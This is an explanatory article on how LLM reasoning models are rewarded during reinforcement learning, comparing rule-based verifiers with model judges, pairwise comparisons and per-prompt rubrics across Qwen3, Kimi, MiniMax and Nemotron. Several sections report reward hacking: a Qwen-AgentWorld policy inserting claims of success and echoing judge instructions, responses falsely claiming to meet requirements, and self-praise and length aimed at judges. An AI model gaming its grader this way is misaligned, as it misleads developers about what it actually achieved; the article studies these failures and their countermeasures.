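| DeepScaleR | 28.7 | 29.9 | 30.5 |
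| Principia Collection | 16.3 | 9.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of checker made little difference on DeepScaleR, whose answers are mostly numbers, but on the Principia Collection it determined whether training helped. There, rule-based checking improved the policy slightly, while general-verifier left it worse than before training.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had an advantage here because it also wrote the problems and produced the reference answers by majority vote over eight attempts. But the policy trained with it also did better on AIME 2024, where the answers are whole numbers from a real competition. Accuracy on AIME was 12.5 per cent before training. It rose to 22.7 per cent with GPT-OSS-120B, but fell to 5.5 per cent with rules and 0.4 per cent with general-verifier.

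General-verifier had the highest recall of the checkers in the earlier table, and none of them had higher precision. To compare checkers on harder answers, Aggarwal and colleagues collected 200 cases in which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed. They had two people label each case and kept the 168 on which the two agreed. General-verifier matched the human labels in 82.7 per cent of these cases, and GPT-OSS-120B matched them in 95.2 per cent.

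Most of that gap comes from wrong answers that general-verifier accepted. The published precision and recall imply that both models accepted 69 correct answers, but general-verifier also accepted about 14 wrong ones, while GPT-OSS-120B accepted only two. Since the base model initially solved few problems of this type, false acceptances would have been especially harmful, as in the invented example above. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect checker can ruin training, though they don't examine which of its errors the policy learned from.

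Math-Verify agreed with the human labels in only 6 per cent of these cases. This does not measure its overall accuracy, because the sample included only cases where it disagreed with o3, so its score had to be low if o3's was high. Math-Verify wrongly accepted 88 answers and wrongly rejected 70, which shows that rules can fail in both directions. Huang and colleagues measured precision above 99 per cent on simpler answers, but that may not hold for matrices and piecewise functions.

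## Which tasks did Qwen3 give to judges?

For Qwen3, the Qwen Team at Alibaba used a language model to score some responses against reference answers and a preference reward model to score others without reference answers. The team used both judges in RL only during the last of four training stages. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes eight open-weight models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, but only the two flagships, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, went through all four stages. Both flagships have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering, and a non-thinking mode for quick replies.

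| Stage | Method | What checked or scored the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start | SFT on long written reasoning | Reference answers, test cases, quality filters, human annotators |
| Reasoning RL | GRPO on 3,995 problems | A verifier for each problem |
| Thinking-mode fusion | SFT on examples for both modes | Rejection sampling, generated checklists |
| General RL | RL on more than 20 tasks | Rules, a model with reference answers, a preference reward model |

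### A model chose the problems for the cold start

The cold start taught the base model to reason at length on mathematics, code, logic and science. Every problem came with a verified reference answer or test cases. The team used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, one of its older general models, to remove prompts that would be hard to verify, such as those with several sub-questions or requests for general text. The team also removed any problem that this model could answer correctly without written reasoning, to keep the policy from learning superficial guessing.

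QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, then wrote several responses to each remaining problem. When it kept failing on a problem, human annotators assessed the accuracy of its responses. The problem may be hard, but its reference answer may also be wrong, and a person is more likely to notice that than a program that compares answers is.

For problems that QwQ-32B had solved at least once, the team filtered the responses further. It removed those with wrong final answers, heavy repetition, obvious guesswork, inappropriate mixing of languages, or a summary that contradicted the reasoning. A program can check a final answer, but recognising guesswork takes judgement, and the team does not say whether people or a model did the judging.

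### Reasoning RL used few problems

For the first RL stage, the Qwen3 team collected 3,995 problem-verifier pairs. It chose problems that the cold start had not used, that covered many subfields, and that were as hard as possible while still being learnable for the model. DeepSeek-R1's supplement lists about 80,000 reasoning prompts, twenty times as many.

Over 170 training steps, the 235B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1 to 85.1 per cent. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* does not describe the individual verifiers. It later says that rule-based rewards were widely used in this stage, so a model may have checked some of the answers. It mentions no preference reward here, so the 15-point gain probably did not come from a model's judgments of quality.

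### Checklists for the non-thinking examples

Thinking-mode fusion was a second round of SFT that added the non-thinking mode to a model so far trained only to reason at length. To preserve what the model had learned in RL, the team used the previous stage's model to answer the cold-start problems again and selected thinking examples from its answers by rejection sampling.

The non-thinking examples covered a wider range of tasks, including creative writing, role-play, question answering and translation. The Qwen Team assessed the quality of these responses with automatically generated checklists. A model's judgement probably affected training here too, since something had to write a checklist for a task like a short story and then apply it. DeepSeek-AI had human annotators verify comparable examples for R1. The Qwen Team doesn't name the model behind the checklists or report how many responses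 failed them.

### Three rewards in general RL

General RL covered more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria. The team groups the abilities it wanted to improve under five headings: following instructions, keeping to a format, matching human preferences on open-ended requests, using tools as an agent, and handling specialised situations such as answering from retrieved documents. It describes the rewards separately:

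| Reward | Tasks named for it | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Instruction following, format adherence | High precision, which prevents problems such as reward hacking |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, given a reference answer | None by name, only "diverse tasks" | Needs no strict answer format, so avoids false negatives |
| Preference reward model, no reference answer | None by name, only "a broader range of queries" | Handles more kinds of request and improves engagement and helpfulness |

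The two lists can be matched only in part. The preference reward model almost certainly scored the open-ended requests, because the team gives helpfulness and engagement as the aims of both. In agent tasks, the policy called tools over several turns and received feedback from real environments, but the team doesn't say whether a program or a model turned the result into a reward. For answers based on retrieved documents, it says only that the rewards encouraged accurate and appropriate responses, to reduce the risk of invented content.

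The team's reason for using rules is sound, but "prevents" is too strong, because Tülu 3's policy sometimes produced strange responses that still satisfied the constraint checks.

Su and colleagues got better results on exam questions with verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than with a rule, which gives some outside support for using the model to judge answers against references. The Qwen Team reports no such comparison and no error rate for the model in this role.

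The reference answer also lets a weaker model grade a stronger one. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores 18.9 on AIME 2024, while the finished Qwen3-32B scores 81.4 in thinking mode. The older model could not solve most of these problems, but it may still recognise when an answer matches the reference.

The Qwen3 team had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct score responses, which can involve more than checking whether an answer matches a reference. A good translation can differ from the reference, for example, so its score depends on how the model weights the differences. Without a list of tasks, readers can't tell how often the model was judging quality rather than recognising a correct answer.

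Qwen3's preference reward model learned from human preference data, whereas DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness model learned from DeepSeek-V3's judgments. A reward model trained on human data doesn't copy another model's preferences, but it may still be easy to exploit. DeepSeek-AI limited its preference rewards to 400 steps because of the risk of exploitation. The Qwen Team doesn't report how long general RL lasted, how many prompts each reward covered, or how it put the three kinds of score on a common scale.

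### What rose and fell after general RL

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives scores for Qwen3-32B after each of the last three stages. These are the results in thinking mode. An asterisk marks a private benchmark that the team built.

| Benchmark | What it tests | After reasoning RL | After fusion | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | Mixed general tasks | 68.6 | 70.9 | 74.9 |
| Arena-Hard | Difficult user requests, compared by a judge model | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
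| CounterFactQA* | Recognising false premises | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
| IFEval | Checkable instructions | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Multi-IF | Instructions in eight languages | 61.4 | 64.6 | 73.0 |
| LengthCtrl* | Creative writing to a set length | 62.6 | 70.6 | 73.5 |
| ThinkFollow* | Switching modes on request | – | 88.7 | 98.9 |
| BFCL v3 | Function calling | 69.0 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| ToolUse* | Tool calling | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
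| MMLU-Redux | General knowledge | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | Programming | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |

General RL raised the scores for chat, instruction following and tool use, and slightly lowered those for knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. The two largest gains were 15.1 points on ToolUse and 10.2 on ThinkFollow, which has one combined score for thinking and non-thinking modes. Both benchmarks are private and closely resemble tasks in the general RL mix.

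The Qwen Team conjectures that training on a broader range of general tasks weakened the model's specialised ability on complex problems, and says it accepted this loss to make the model more versatile.

The table gives some reason to doubt that judged rewards were the main cause. Most of the fall on AIME came during fusion, which was SFT. General RL then lowered the score by 0.5 points. The team sampled 64 answers to each of the 30 AIME questions, so this drop is about ten correct answers out of 1,920 and could easily be chance. On LiveCodeBench, the score fell 1.2 points during fusion and 1.5 points during general RL.

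In non-thinking mode, general RL raised the AIME score from 28.5 to 31.0 and the GPQA-Diamond score from 50.4 to 54.6. Only the MMLU-Redux score fell, by one point. So the same updates didn't make the model worse at mathematics in general. If the team's explanation is right, it applies mainly to long reasoning.

The rule-based rewards and the preference reward model may each have contributed to the gains on both IFEval and Arena-Hard. Rules scored instruction following in training, and a program scores IFEval, so the rules probably produced much of the 6.6-point gain there. The preference reward model may have added to that gain by favouring responses that followed instructions. It may also account for the 4.4-point gain on Arena-Hard, although following instructions more closely should also raise scores from Arena-Hard's judge.

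The team introduced the three rewards and the new tasks together in general RL, and reports no run that leaves out a single reward. The table is therefore evidence that the whole stage made the model better at general tasks, but not that the model needed a judge for any of them.

General RL can also account for less of the Arena-Hard score in Qwen3 than in DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-32B scored 86.8 before the team introduced a preference reward, while R1's predecessor Dev3 scored 75.6 before its last stage. Qwen3 may have learned a style that judges score highly by imitating QwQ-32B, which supplied its cold-start examples and scores 89.5 on the same benchmark, so its early score is not proof that reasoning RL taught it to chat.

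### The smaller models learned from the flagships

The other six Qwen3 models (0.6B to 14B, and 30B-A3B) skipped the four stages. They first learned to imitate responses from larger models in both modes. Each model then generated its own responses and learned to match the probabilities that Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B gave to each token.

The rewards influenced these models only through their teachers, but much of the effect seems to have transferred. Qwen3-14B scores 91.7 on Arena-Hard in thinking mode, only 2.1 points below Qwen3-32B.

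The team compared this kind of distillation with RL on an 8B model, starting both runs from the same checkpoint. RL raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 55.0 to 67.6 per cent in 17,920 GPU hours, while distillation raised it to 74.4 per cent in 1,800 GPU hours. The comparison used only mathematics and code, so it doesn't show whether a small model learns conversational preferences better from a teacher or from a reward model.

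### Rules and judges in Qwen3-VL

The Qwen Team again combined program checks with model judgements to train its next generation of models that handle images and text. The general RL stage in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) covers tasks such as answering questions about images, writing captions, reading text, parsing documents, locating objects and telling the time from a clock.

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes two kinds of reward, where Qwen3 had three. Rules score tasks with a verifiable answer, and the team again names format adherence and instruction following among these. For more open-ended tasks, where it considers strict matching inadequate, the team uses Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct or Qwen3 as a judge. Both are general models rather than reward models trained on preferences. The team gives nearly the same reasons as it did for Qwen3.

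### Qwen-AgentWorld relies mostly on a judge

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) balances verifiable and model-judged rewards very differently. The Qwen Team trains models to simulate the environments that AI agents work in. Given a session's history and an agent's next action, the model predicts what the environment will return, such as the text a terminal prints after a command. The real output is available for comparison, but requiring an exact match would be too strict because a simulator cannot predict, for example, the process number that a real computer will assign.

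The team therefore uses a judge with a rubric of five criteria: format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The judge scores each from 1 to 5, and the reward is the average multiplied by 5, so it ranges from 5 to 25. Under the rubric, content that the session fully determines, such as the text of a file written earlier, must match the real output exactly. Timestamps and process numbers only have to be plausible.

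Some of the training data also comes with a program that checks the prediction and returns 0 or 1, which the team rescales to 0 or 25. The team combines the judge's score and the program's result "at 9:1". It describes rule-based rewards as an objective anchor that reduces reward hacking.

The team doesn't make clear whether 9 to 1 is a weight or a share of the data. It writes that only a subset of the data has a verifier, which would fit a share, and that the verifier grounds "a fraction of the reward" in correctness, which would fit either. The difference affects how well the verifier could keep the reward tied to correctness.

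If the 9 to 1 ratio is a weighting, a prediction that the judge rates 4 on average gets a total of 20.5 if it passes the verifier and 18 if it fails. A failing prediction could make up the difference by raising its average rating by a little over half a point, perhaps by flattering the judge. If the ratio is instead a split of the data, the judge alone decides the reward on nine prompts in ten, and flattery has no effect on the rest.

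A weight of one-tenth could still give the verifier considerable influence where it applies. If half the rollouts for a prompt pass, the verifier's weighted score has a standard deviation of 1.25. If the judge's average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2, its weighted score varies by only 0.9. (These numbers are the writer's own illustration.)

The team observed the policy gaming the judge by adding phrases to its predictions that said the operation had succeeded and every field was correct, and by repeating key terms from the judge's instructions. In response, the team used the verifier, the exact-match requirement for predictable content, and a parser that passes only the predicted output to the judge, without the policy's reasoning. The team does not report how much each measure helped, and its account of the reward includes no run without the verifier.

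The paper compares the rubric with two other judged rewards but gives no scores. In the first, the judge saw the real output and picked the closer of two predictions, one from the current policy and one from the initial policy. Training converged slowly, which the team attributes to a sparse reward and unstable choices when both predictions were plausible. In the second, the judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real environment. That reward barely worked, mainly because the judge rejected too many good predictions. These comparisons support choosing the rubric over other ways of using a judge, but they don't test the rule-based part.

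### Did the judged scores reflect better predictions?

The team tested RL separately from the earlier stages of world-model training by running it on terminal sessions alone, starting from a model without that training. The terminal score on the team's benchmark rose from 32.8 to 47.0 within 100 steps. Scores also rose by 5.0 to 11.8 points in software engineering, search and tool use, none of which were in the RL data.

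The team interprets this as general knowledge of how environments behave, which is plausible. But the benchmark uses the same five-part rubric as the reward, so a habit that judges scored highly in training could also raise benchmark scores in every domain.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* includes a separate set of tests scored by programs, which offers a partial check. These compare the base models with the finished ones, so the differences reflect all three stages of training:

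| Model and domain | Rubric score, before → after | Program-checked accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 35B, all domains | 47.7 → 56.4 | 48.2 → 57.3 |
| 397B, all domains | 54.7 → 58.7 | 60.0 → 67.1 |
| 397B, search only | 30.8 → 37.8 | 63.5 → 59.0 |

The averages rise on both measures, which suggests that the models became better simulators and didn't just learn to score well with a judge. On search, however, the larger model's rubric score rose while its accuracy on the programmed checks fell. This may be because the programs check only whether the simulator obeys explicit instructions and keeps track of earlier events, while the rubric also covers realism and completeness.

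The programmed tests also depend partly on the rubric and a judge model. When building the tests, the team kept only cases where the program's result agreed with labels from the rubric. It then added a judge model to remove wrong outputs that the programs might pass.

In a further experiment, the team used the 397B model to simulate the environment for training another agent. The team created about 4,000 simulated tasks based on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, and generated a rubric for each task describing the expected final state. The reward came from the rubric, so neither the environment nor the reward required a real working system. The agent's score on Claw-Eval, a separate benchmark, rose from 65.4 to 69.7, compared with 66.7 when Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model, was the simulator.

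## How do recipes reward tasks by comparing responses?

In DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, a preference reward model scored one response at a time. Several recipes since June 2025 have a model compare responses during RL and turn its judgments into the reward. They use this method mainly for creative writing, advice and open conversation, which have no answer key.

Good poems about a lighthouse may have hardly a line in common, so a stored poem can't serve as the correct answer. Good advice depends on the person asking. A recent graduate and a parent of school-age children who ask "Should I take the job abroad?" need different replies, and the best reply may be a question. In open conversation, even the aim can be unclear, since someone who describes a bad day may want sympathy or a plan.

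A judge is more likely to distinguish between two poems if it is asked which is better than if it scores each one separately. If it scored four competent poems out of ten, all four might get 8, and equal rewards give GRPO no training signal. Developers who use comparisons then need a way to convert them into a numerical reward for each response.

### From verdicts to rewards

Suppose the policy writes four poems for one prompt and a judge compares all six pairs. Poem A wins all three of its comparisons, B wins two, C wins one and D wins none. Each poem's reward can be the share of comparisons it won. Alternatively, the judge can compare each poem with a fixed baseline, such as a poem chosen before training, and return 1 for better, 0 for similar and −1 for worse. The verdicts here are invented, and the arithmetic is the writer's own:

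| Poem | Share of comparisons won | GRPO advantage | Reward against the baseline | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.34 | 1 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.33 | −0.45 | 0 | −0.30 |
| D | 0.00 | −1.34 | −1 | −1.51 |

When responses in a group are compared with each other, every comparison has a winner and a loser, so the average share of wins is always one half. Four bad poems can therefore earn the same rewards as four excellent ones, and the average reward stays the same even as the policy improves. If each poem is instead compared with a fixed baseline, the average rises as the poems get better, so developers can track progress. But once every poem beats the baseline, all the rewards are equal and the policy stops learning from that prompt. The same happens when no poem can match the baseline.

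Counting wins also ignores how much better one response is than another. If the four poems are almost equally good and the judge still ranks them, they earn the same rewards as before. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't fix this, because counting wins has already turned a slight difference in quality into a large difference in reward.

Comparing every pair of responses takes a lot of computation. A group of *n* responses requires *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four responses and 120 for 16. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's batches had 32 questions with 16 responses each, so comparing every pair would take 3,840 comparisons per training step, or twice that if the judge saw each pair in both orders to cancel out position bias. Comparing each response with a fixed baseline instead would take 512 comparisons.

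Arranging the responses in a ring and comparing each one only with its two neighbours also reduces the number of comparisons to 512. The four poems need four comparisons instead of six. A wins both of its comparisons and D loses both, but B and C win one each, so they no longer receive different rewards.

### Kimi K2 judges its own responses

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (July 2025) describes a model with 1.04 trillion parameters that answers without extended reasoning, so it is not a reasoning model in the usual sense. The paper is still relevant because it explains comparison rewards in detail, and Moonshot AI developed these rewards further in later models.

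The Kimi Team divides K2's RL tasks into a "Verifiable Rewards Gym" and general prompts on which the model compares its own responses. Despite the name, programs don't decide every reward in the gym:

| Task in the gym | What the reward relies on |
|---|---|
| Mathematics, science and logic | Questions with known answers |
| Programming and software engineering | Unit tests |
| Instructions with measurable constraints, such as length | Code that checks the constraint |
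| Instructions that need interpretation | A judge model |
| Faithfulness to the context | A judge trained to find unsupported factual claims |
| Safety under attempted jailbreaks | A judge model with a rubric for the task |

For instruction following, the team added a separate check for responses that contain false claims of having met a requirement. If a response includes a claim that it has kept to a formal tone, for example, a judge might accept the claim without checking it.

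The team modelled the faithfulness judge on the evaluation method of FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that tests whether answers stick to a supplied document. K2 scores 88.5 on it, compared with 68.3 for DeepSeek-V3. Because the reward resembles the test, the gap may overstate how much more faithful K2 is in general.

For subjective tasks, K2 is both the policy and the judge, which the team calls the critic. *Kimi K2* describes the process in these steps:

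1. During SFT, the team teaches K2 to judge, using open-source and in-house preference data.
2. In RL, K2 writes several responses to a general prompt.
3. The critic compares the responses in pairs, guided by rubrics, and ranks them.
4. RL makes the higher-ranked responses more likely.

The K2 team doesn't publish the formula that converts the ranking into a reward, or the scale of that reward. The scale matters because K2, like Kimi k1.5, doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation, so the scale affects how much influence general prompts have relative to verifiable ones.

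The critic uses three kinds of rubric. The core rubrics cover clarity and relevance, fluent and engaging conversation, and an objective tone without flattery or comments on the user's question. Under the prescriptive rubrics, which the team wrote to eliminate reward hacking, a response must not open by complimenting the user or the question, or explain why it is a good response. Human annotators wrote the remaining rubrics for particular kinds of instruction.

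The ban on self-praise addresses an exploit similar to the one Qwen-AgentWorld's policy used against its judge. But a ban covers only the exploits its writers anticipated, and the policy can still learn others.

The rubrics don't fully determine K2's verdicts as critic. The team can make some rubrics mandatory, but K2 may weigh the others against its "internal priors", meaning the preferences it has already learned. An outsider who had every rubric therefore couldn't predict the rewards without access to the critic.

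### Updating the critic with verified results

A judge that stays fixed during RL can become less reliable as the policy starts to write responses unlike those the judge learned from. The Kimi Team therefore keeps training the critic, using the policy's latest responses to prompts with verifiable rewards.

Suppose K2 writes two solutions to a mathematics problem and only one reaches the right answer. The team could then train the critic to prefer the correct solution. *Kimi K2* doesn't specify the training examples or the loss, so this is only an illustration. The team says the updates carry objective signals from verifiable tasks into the critic's judgement of subjective ones, and adjust its standards as the policy changes.

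There is some reason to expect this transfer. A critic that gets better at spotting false steps in proofs may also get better at spotting false claims in travel guides. Checking whether a program meets its specification is a bit like checking whether a letter does what the user asked. Training on recent responses should also make the critic more familiar with the policy's current style.

The transfer is much less plausible for matters of taste. Knowing which of two solutions is correct doesn't help the critic judge which of two poems is more moving. A critic could become excellent at mathematics and still prefer a certain kind of ornate verse, and the policy would keep learning to write it.

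The Kimi Team could have tested this by freezing a copy of the critic at the start of RL, then measuring how often the frozen and updated versions each agreed with people about which of two stories was better. *Kimi K2* reports no such measurement. It says the method improved creative writing and understanding of users' intentions, among other things, but gives no scores for a policy trained without the self-critique reward. Its ablations concern pre-training choices, such as the optimiser, the model's architecture and the rephrasing of training text.

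The finished K2 model does well on open-ended tasks. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2.0, which a language model judges, its win rate is 85.0 per cent, compared with 72.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68.5 for Claude Opus 4. On the benchmark's hard prompts, K2 trails Claude Opus 4 by 54.5 to 59.7. K2 also ranked fifth overall, and first among open models, on the LMSYS Arena leaderboard of 17 July 2025, based on more than 3,000 user votes. These votes make it less likely that K2 merely learned to score well with a model judge, but they don't isolate the effect of the comparison reward from that of the base model, the SFT data or the rest of RL.

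### K2's rubrics favour confident answers

In an appendix, the Kimi Team warns that its rubrics may favour responses that sound confident even when a question is ambiguous or subjective. It attributes this to the prescriptive rules, which prohibit disclaimers and hedging such as "I might be wrong", and to the core rubric on clarity, which calls for a single, well-defined answer when a user expects a choice. As a result, K2's responses may sometimes sound more certain than they should.

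This weakness matters most for advice, one of the tasks that comparison rewards are meant to cover. If someone asks whether to leave a job, the honest answer may depend on their savings, health and other options. A critic following these rubrics could rank a firm "yes" above a reply that explains what the decision depends on. The team suggests that later versions handle uncertainty more carefully.

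The two published prescriptive rules ban praise for the user and explanations of the response's own merits, but neither covers hedging. The critic's actual instructions may therefore be longer than the published list, and other published rubrics may also be incomplete.

### Kimi K2.5 extends the judge to tasks with a verifier

The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) keeps rule-based rewards for tasks with verifiable solutions and uses generative reward models for general tasks. It also applies them "on top of verified reward signals" for coding agents, search agents and agents that produce documents or other artefacts. K2 used comparisons mainly for tasks that a program could not check, but in K2.5 a model's judgement can also affect the reward when a program has checked the result.

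The Kimi Team's reason is that users care about qualities that are hard to capture with rules, including helpfulness, an appropriate level of detail and the visual appeal of what an agent makes. For example, a web page can pass every test and still be ugly. In Tülu 3's experiment, adding a preference score to a verified reward made results worse, but the experiment used school mathematics, where such qualities hardly matter.

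The report's description of the rewards doesn't specify whether the team adds the two signals or gates one on the other, so an attractive page that fails some tests might outscore a plain one that passes them all. The description also doesn't specify whether the reward models compare responses, as K2's critic did, or score them one at a time. To reduce reward hacking, the team uses several alternative rubrics suited to different tasks, so that the policy can't optimize for just one.

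K2.5 also uses programs to score more tasks. For images, the programs measure how much a predicted region overlaps the correct one, how many characters differ when the model reads text, and how far its object count is from the correct number. These rewards can give partial credit without a model judging the answer, although Kimi K2 checks the answers to some visual puzzles.

The team tested its length control on Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier reasoning model. Alternating between training phases with and without a token budget cut output by 25 to 30 per cent with little effect on scores. The team's account of the generative reward models includes no such comparison. Moonshot AI's next report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and lists RL among the highlights of its post-training.

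### MiniMax-M1 compares responses with a fixed answer

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a reasoning model that learned from comparisons with a fixed baseline. Most of its RL data had rule-based rewards: nearly 50,000 mathematics problems, 53,000 logic puzzles, 30,000 programming problems and several thousand software engineering tasks. A generative reward model helped score the 25,000 general prompts, about 15 per cent of the total.

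MiniMax divided the general prompts by whether they had a correct answer. For those that did, such as science and other factual questions, the reward model compared each response with the correct answer, as in Kimi k1.5 and Seed1.5-Thinking, but graded it on a five-point scale.

MiniMax tested the reward model in this role in two ways. It measured the model's accuracy on human-labelled examples, many of which rules had judged wrongly. It also had the model pick the best of several responses to a question. The difference between how often at least one response was correct and how often the model picked a correct one shows how often it chose a wrong response when a correct one was available.

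For creative writing and other tasks without a correct answer, MiniMax gave each prompt a reference answer as a baseline. Several models wrote candidates, and MiniMax evaluated their quality internally, then ran a Swiss-style tournament to choose the most suitable one. Such tournaments last a limited number of rounds and usually pair competitors with similar scores, so they can rank a large field without every possible match. During RL, the reward model compared each response with the reference answer and returned −1, 0 or 1.

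The reference for a story is only one decent example, unlike the answer to a science question, and a response can earn the full reward without resembling it. MiniMax doesn't report how the 25,000 prompts divide between the two groups, so we don't know what share of that 15 per cent the comparison reward covered. For instructions with explicit constraints, responses received a rule-based reward for meeting them and a model-based reward for quality.

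*Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes a simpler version that Shopee, an e-commerce company, used for CompassMax-V3-Thinking. When a prompt had a reference answer, a response earned 1 if the judge considered it at least as good as the reference and 0 otherwise. In the example with four poems, A, B and C would all earn 1, so the policy would learn only to avoid D.

### How MiniMax dealt with length bias

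MiniMax found that its generative reward models preferred longer responses to shorter ones that might be better, whatever the quality of the reasoning.

Before RL, MiniMax tried to remove length bias by training the reward model on responses of many lengths and qualities, adding examples designed to expose its weaknesses, and refining its architecture. It also used judgments that stayed the same when the two responses swapped places. *MiniMax-M1* reports that work done before RL often failed to prevent length bias during RL. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set may be a poor guide to its value in training, as *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also argues.

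MiniMax therefore monitored response length while training the policy. When responses grew longer and earned more reward without any gain in task success or depth of reasoning, MiniMax immediately recalibrated the reward model. It also reshaped, clipped and normalised the rewards so that responses with extreme scores had less influence on the policy.

This is a sensible response to a judge whose flaws appear only when a policy is trained against it. However, the detection depends on an independent measure of success, which a request for a story lacks. MiniMax doesn't explain how it measured success on such tasks, how it recalibrated the reward model, or how often it had to. It says the monitoring worked, but publishes no curves of length and quality before and after a correction to show how well.

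MiniMax began RL with only the rule-checked reasoning tasks, then gradually mixed in the general ones while adjusting the balance between them. It says this preserved the model's skill in mathematics and code as it learned the general tasks. DeepSeek-AI also introduced general prompts late, but did so to limit reward hacking. MiniMax's schedule would also reduce the policy's exposure to the model judge, though its stated aim was to prevent forgetting.

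After the first RL run, MiniMax extended the maximum response from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens and shifted the data towards harder problems, such as difficult mathematics and code. The score on AIME 2024 rose from 83.3 to 86.0, while the score on MultiChallenge, a test of conversations over several turns, stayed at 44.7. These results are consistent with the change in data but provide little evidence about the effect of the comparison reward. MiniMax's controlled comparison of RL algorithms used only mathematics, and it reports no run on the general tasks without the comparison reward or with a different order of tasks.

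### Nemotron's judge and the cost of comparing every pair

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) returned to comparing responses within a group. Its generative reward model takes two responses and gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, then ranks the pair on a scale from 1 to 6. The scores preserve some information about how much better one response is, which a count of wins discards. The ranking can separate two responses with the same helpfulness score.

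NVIDIA calls this stage RL from human feedback, although a model supplies the rewards. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which reuses the same training data and judging method, describes the judge as a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model further trained on preferences. The judge writes out the strengths and weaknesses of both responses before scoring them.

Comparing every pair among 16 responses to a prompt takes 120 calls to this large model, which writes out its reasoning each time. *Nemotron 3 Nano* highlights that number, but *Nemotron-Cascade 2* still compares all pairs to ensure a high-quality training signal. More comparisons should make a response's reward depend less on which others it was compared with, but they can't remove a bias that affects every verdict.

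The comparison stage uses different prompts from the mathematics and code tasks that programs can check. They come from the public preference dataset HelpSteer3, a subset of prompts that people had used to compare chatbots, and synthetic safety data. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA trained the judge and the policy on the same prompts, so the judge may be more reliable in this stage than on unfamiliar requests.

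Responses also grew rapidly longer here, but for a different reason than at MiniMax. Most of the growth was in the policy's reasoning, and NVIDIA's judge receives only the final answer, so a preference for long text couldn't directly reward longer reasoning. NVIDIA therefore distinguishes the growth from reward hacking and compares it to DeepSeek-R1's use of more reasoning to earn better rewards. But NVIDIA considers much of the extra reasoning redundant for ordinary chat prompts.

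NVIDIA's remedy also compares length within each group. A response gains reward if it is short for its group and loses reward if it is long, with separate weights for the reasoning and the final answer. These adjustments add up to zero across the group, so they change which responses training favours without raising the average reward. The shortest reasoning and the shortest answer can earn a further bonus, but only if the response is good enough. Kimi k1.5's length reward had a similar condition, based on correctness rather than helpfulness.

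*Nemotron-Cascade 2* keeps both mechanisms and reports that they effectively limit token growth without sacrificing quality. This claim concerns length control and doesn't isolate what the comparisons themselves added to the policy, which would require a run on the same prompts with a different reward.

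## What happens when each prompt carries its own grading criteria?

Kimi K2's judge applied general rubrics, covering qualities such as clarity and an objective tone, to many different requests. Since late 2025, several developers have given each prompt its own rubric. A judge grades the response on each criterion, and the training code combines the grades into one score.

### A medical question with four criteria

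Suppose a parent asks, "My three-year-old has had a fever since last night. Can I give her aspirin?" Doctors advise against aspirin for young children because of its link with Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious illness. Response A warns against aspirin, suggests paracetamol at the dose for the child's age, and names one symptom that needs a doctor. It runs to 180 words. Response B approves a small dose of aspirin, mentions paracetamol at the right dose as an alternative, and names two such symptoms, all in 90 words. A rubric with invented weights might produce these marks:

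| Criterion | Weight | What can check it | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against aspirin | 4 | Judge | 4 | 0 |
| Names at least two symptoms that need a doctor | 3 | Judge | 1.5 | 3 |
| Suggests a safer medicine at the dose for her age | 2 | Judge | 2 | 2 |
| Stays under 150 words | 1 | Program | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | | 7.5 | 6 |

Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as

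r = (s_1 + … + s_M) / W

where s_j is the mark on criterion *j*, *M* is the number of criteria and *W* is their total weight. Response A therefore earns 0.75 and response B earns 0.60. Dividing by the total weight keeps every reward between 0 and 1, so a long rubric doesn't produce larger rewards than a short one.

Neither response meets all four criteria, so a check that required all four would give both responses 0, and GRPO would get no training signal from them. The rubric gives partial credit, and readers can see from the marks why A scored higher.

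But adding the marks lets response B earn 0.60 despite its dangerous advice. Suppose a third response, C, is a single sentence telling the parent not to use aspirin. It gets 4 marks for the warning and 1 for brevity, for a reward of 0.50. GRPO's advantages are then about 1.30 for A, −0.16 for B and −1.14 for C, so training discourages the short, safe answer much more than the dangerous one.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents Huawei's RLR³ recipe, fixes this with a gate. The recipe marks some criteria as essential, and a response that fails any of them gets no reward. If the warning against aspirin is essential, B's reward falls to 0 and the advantages become 1.07 for A, −1.34 for B and 0.27 for C.

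### Between a verifier and a free judgement

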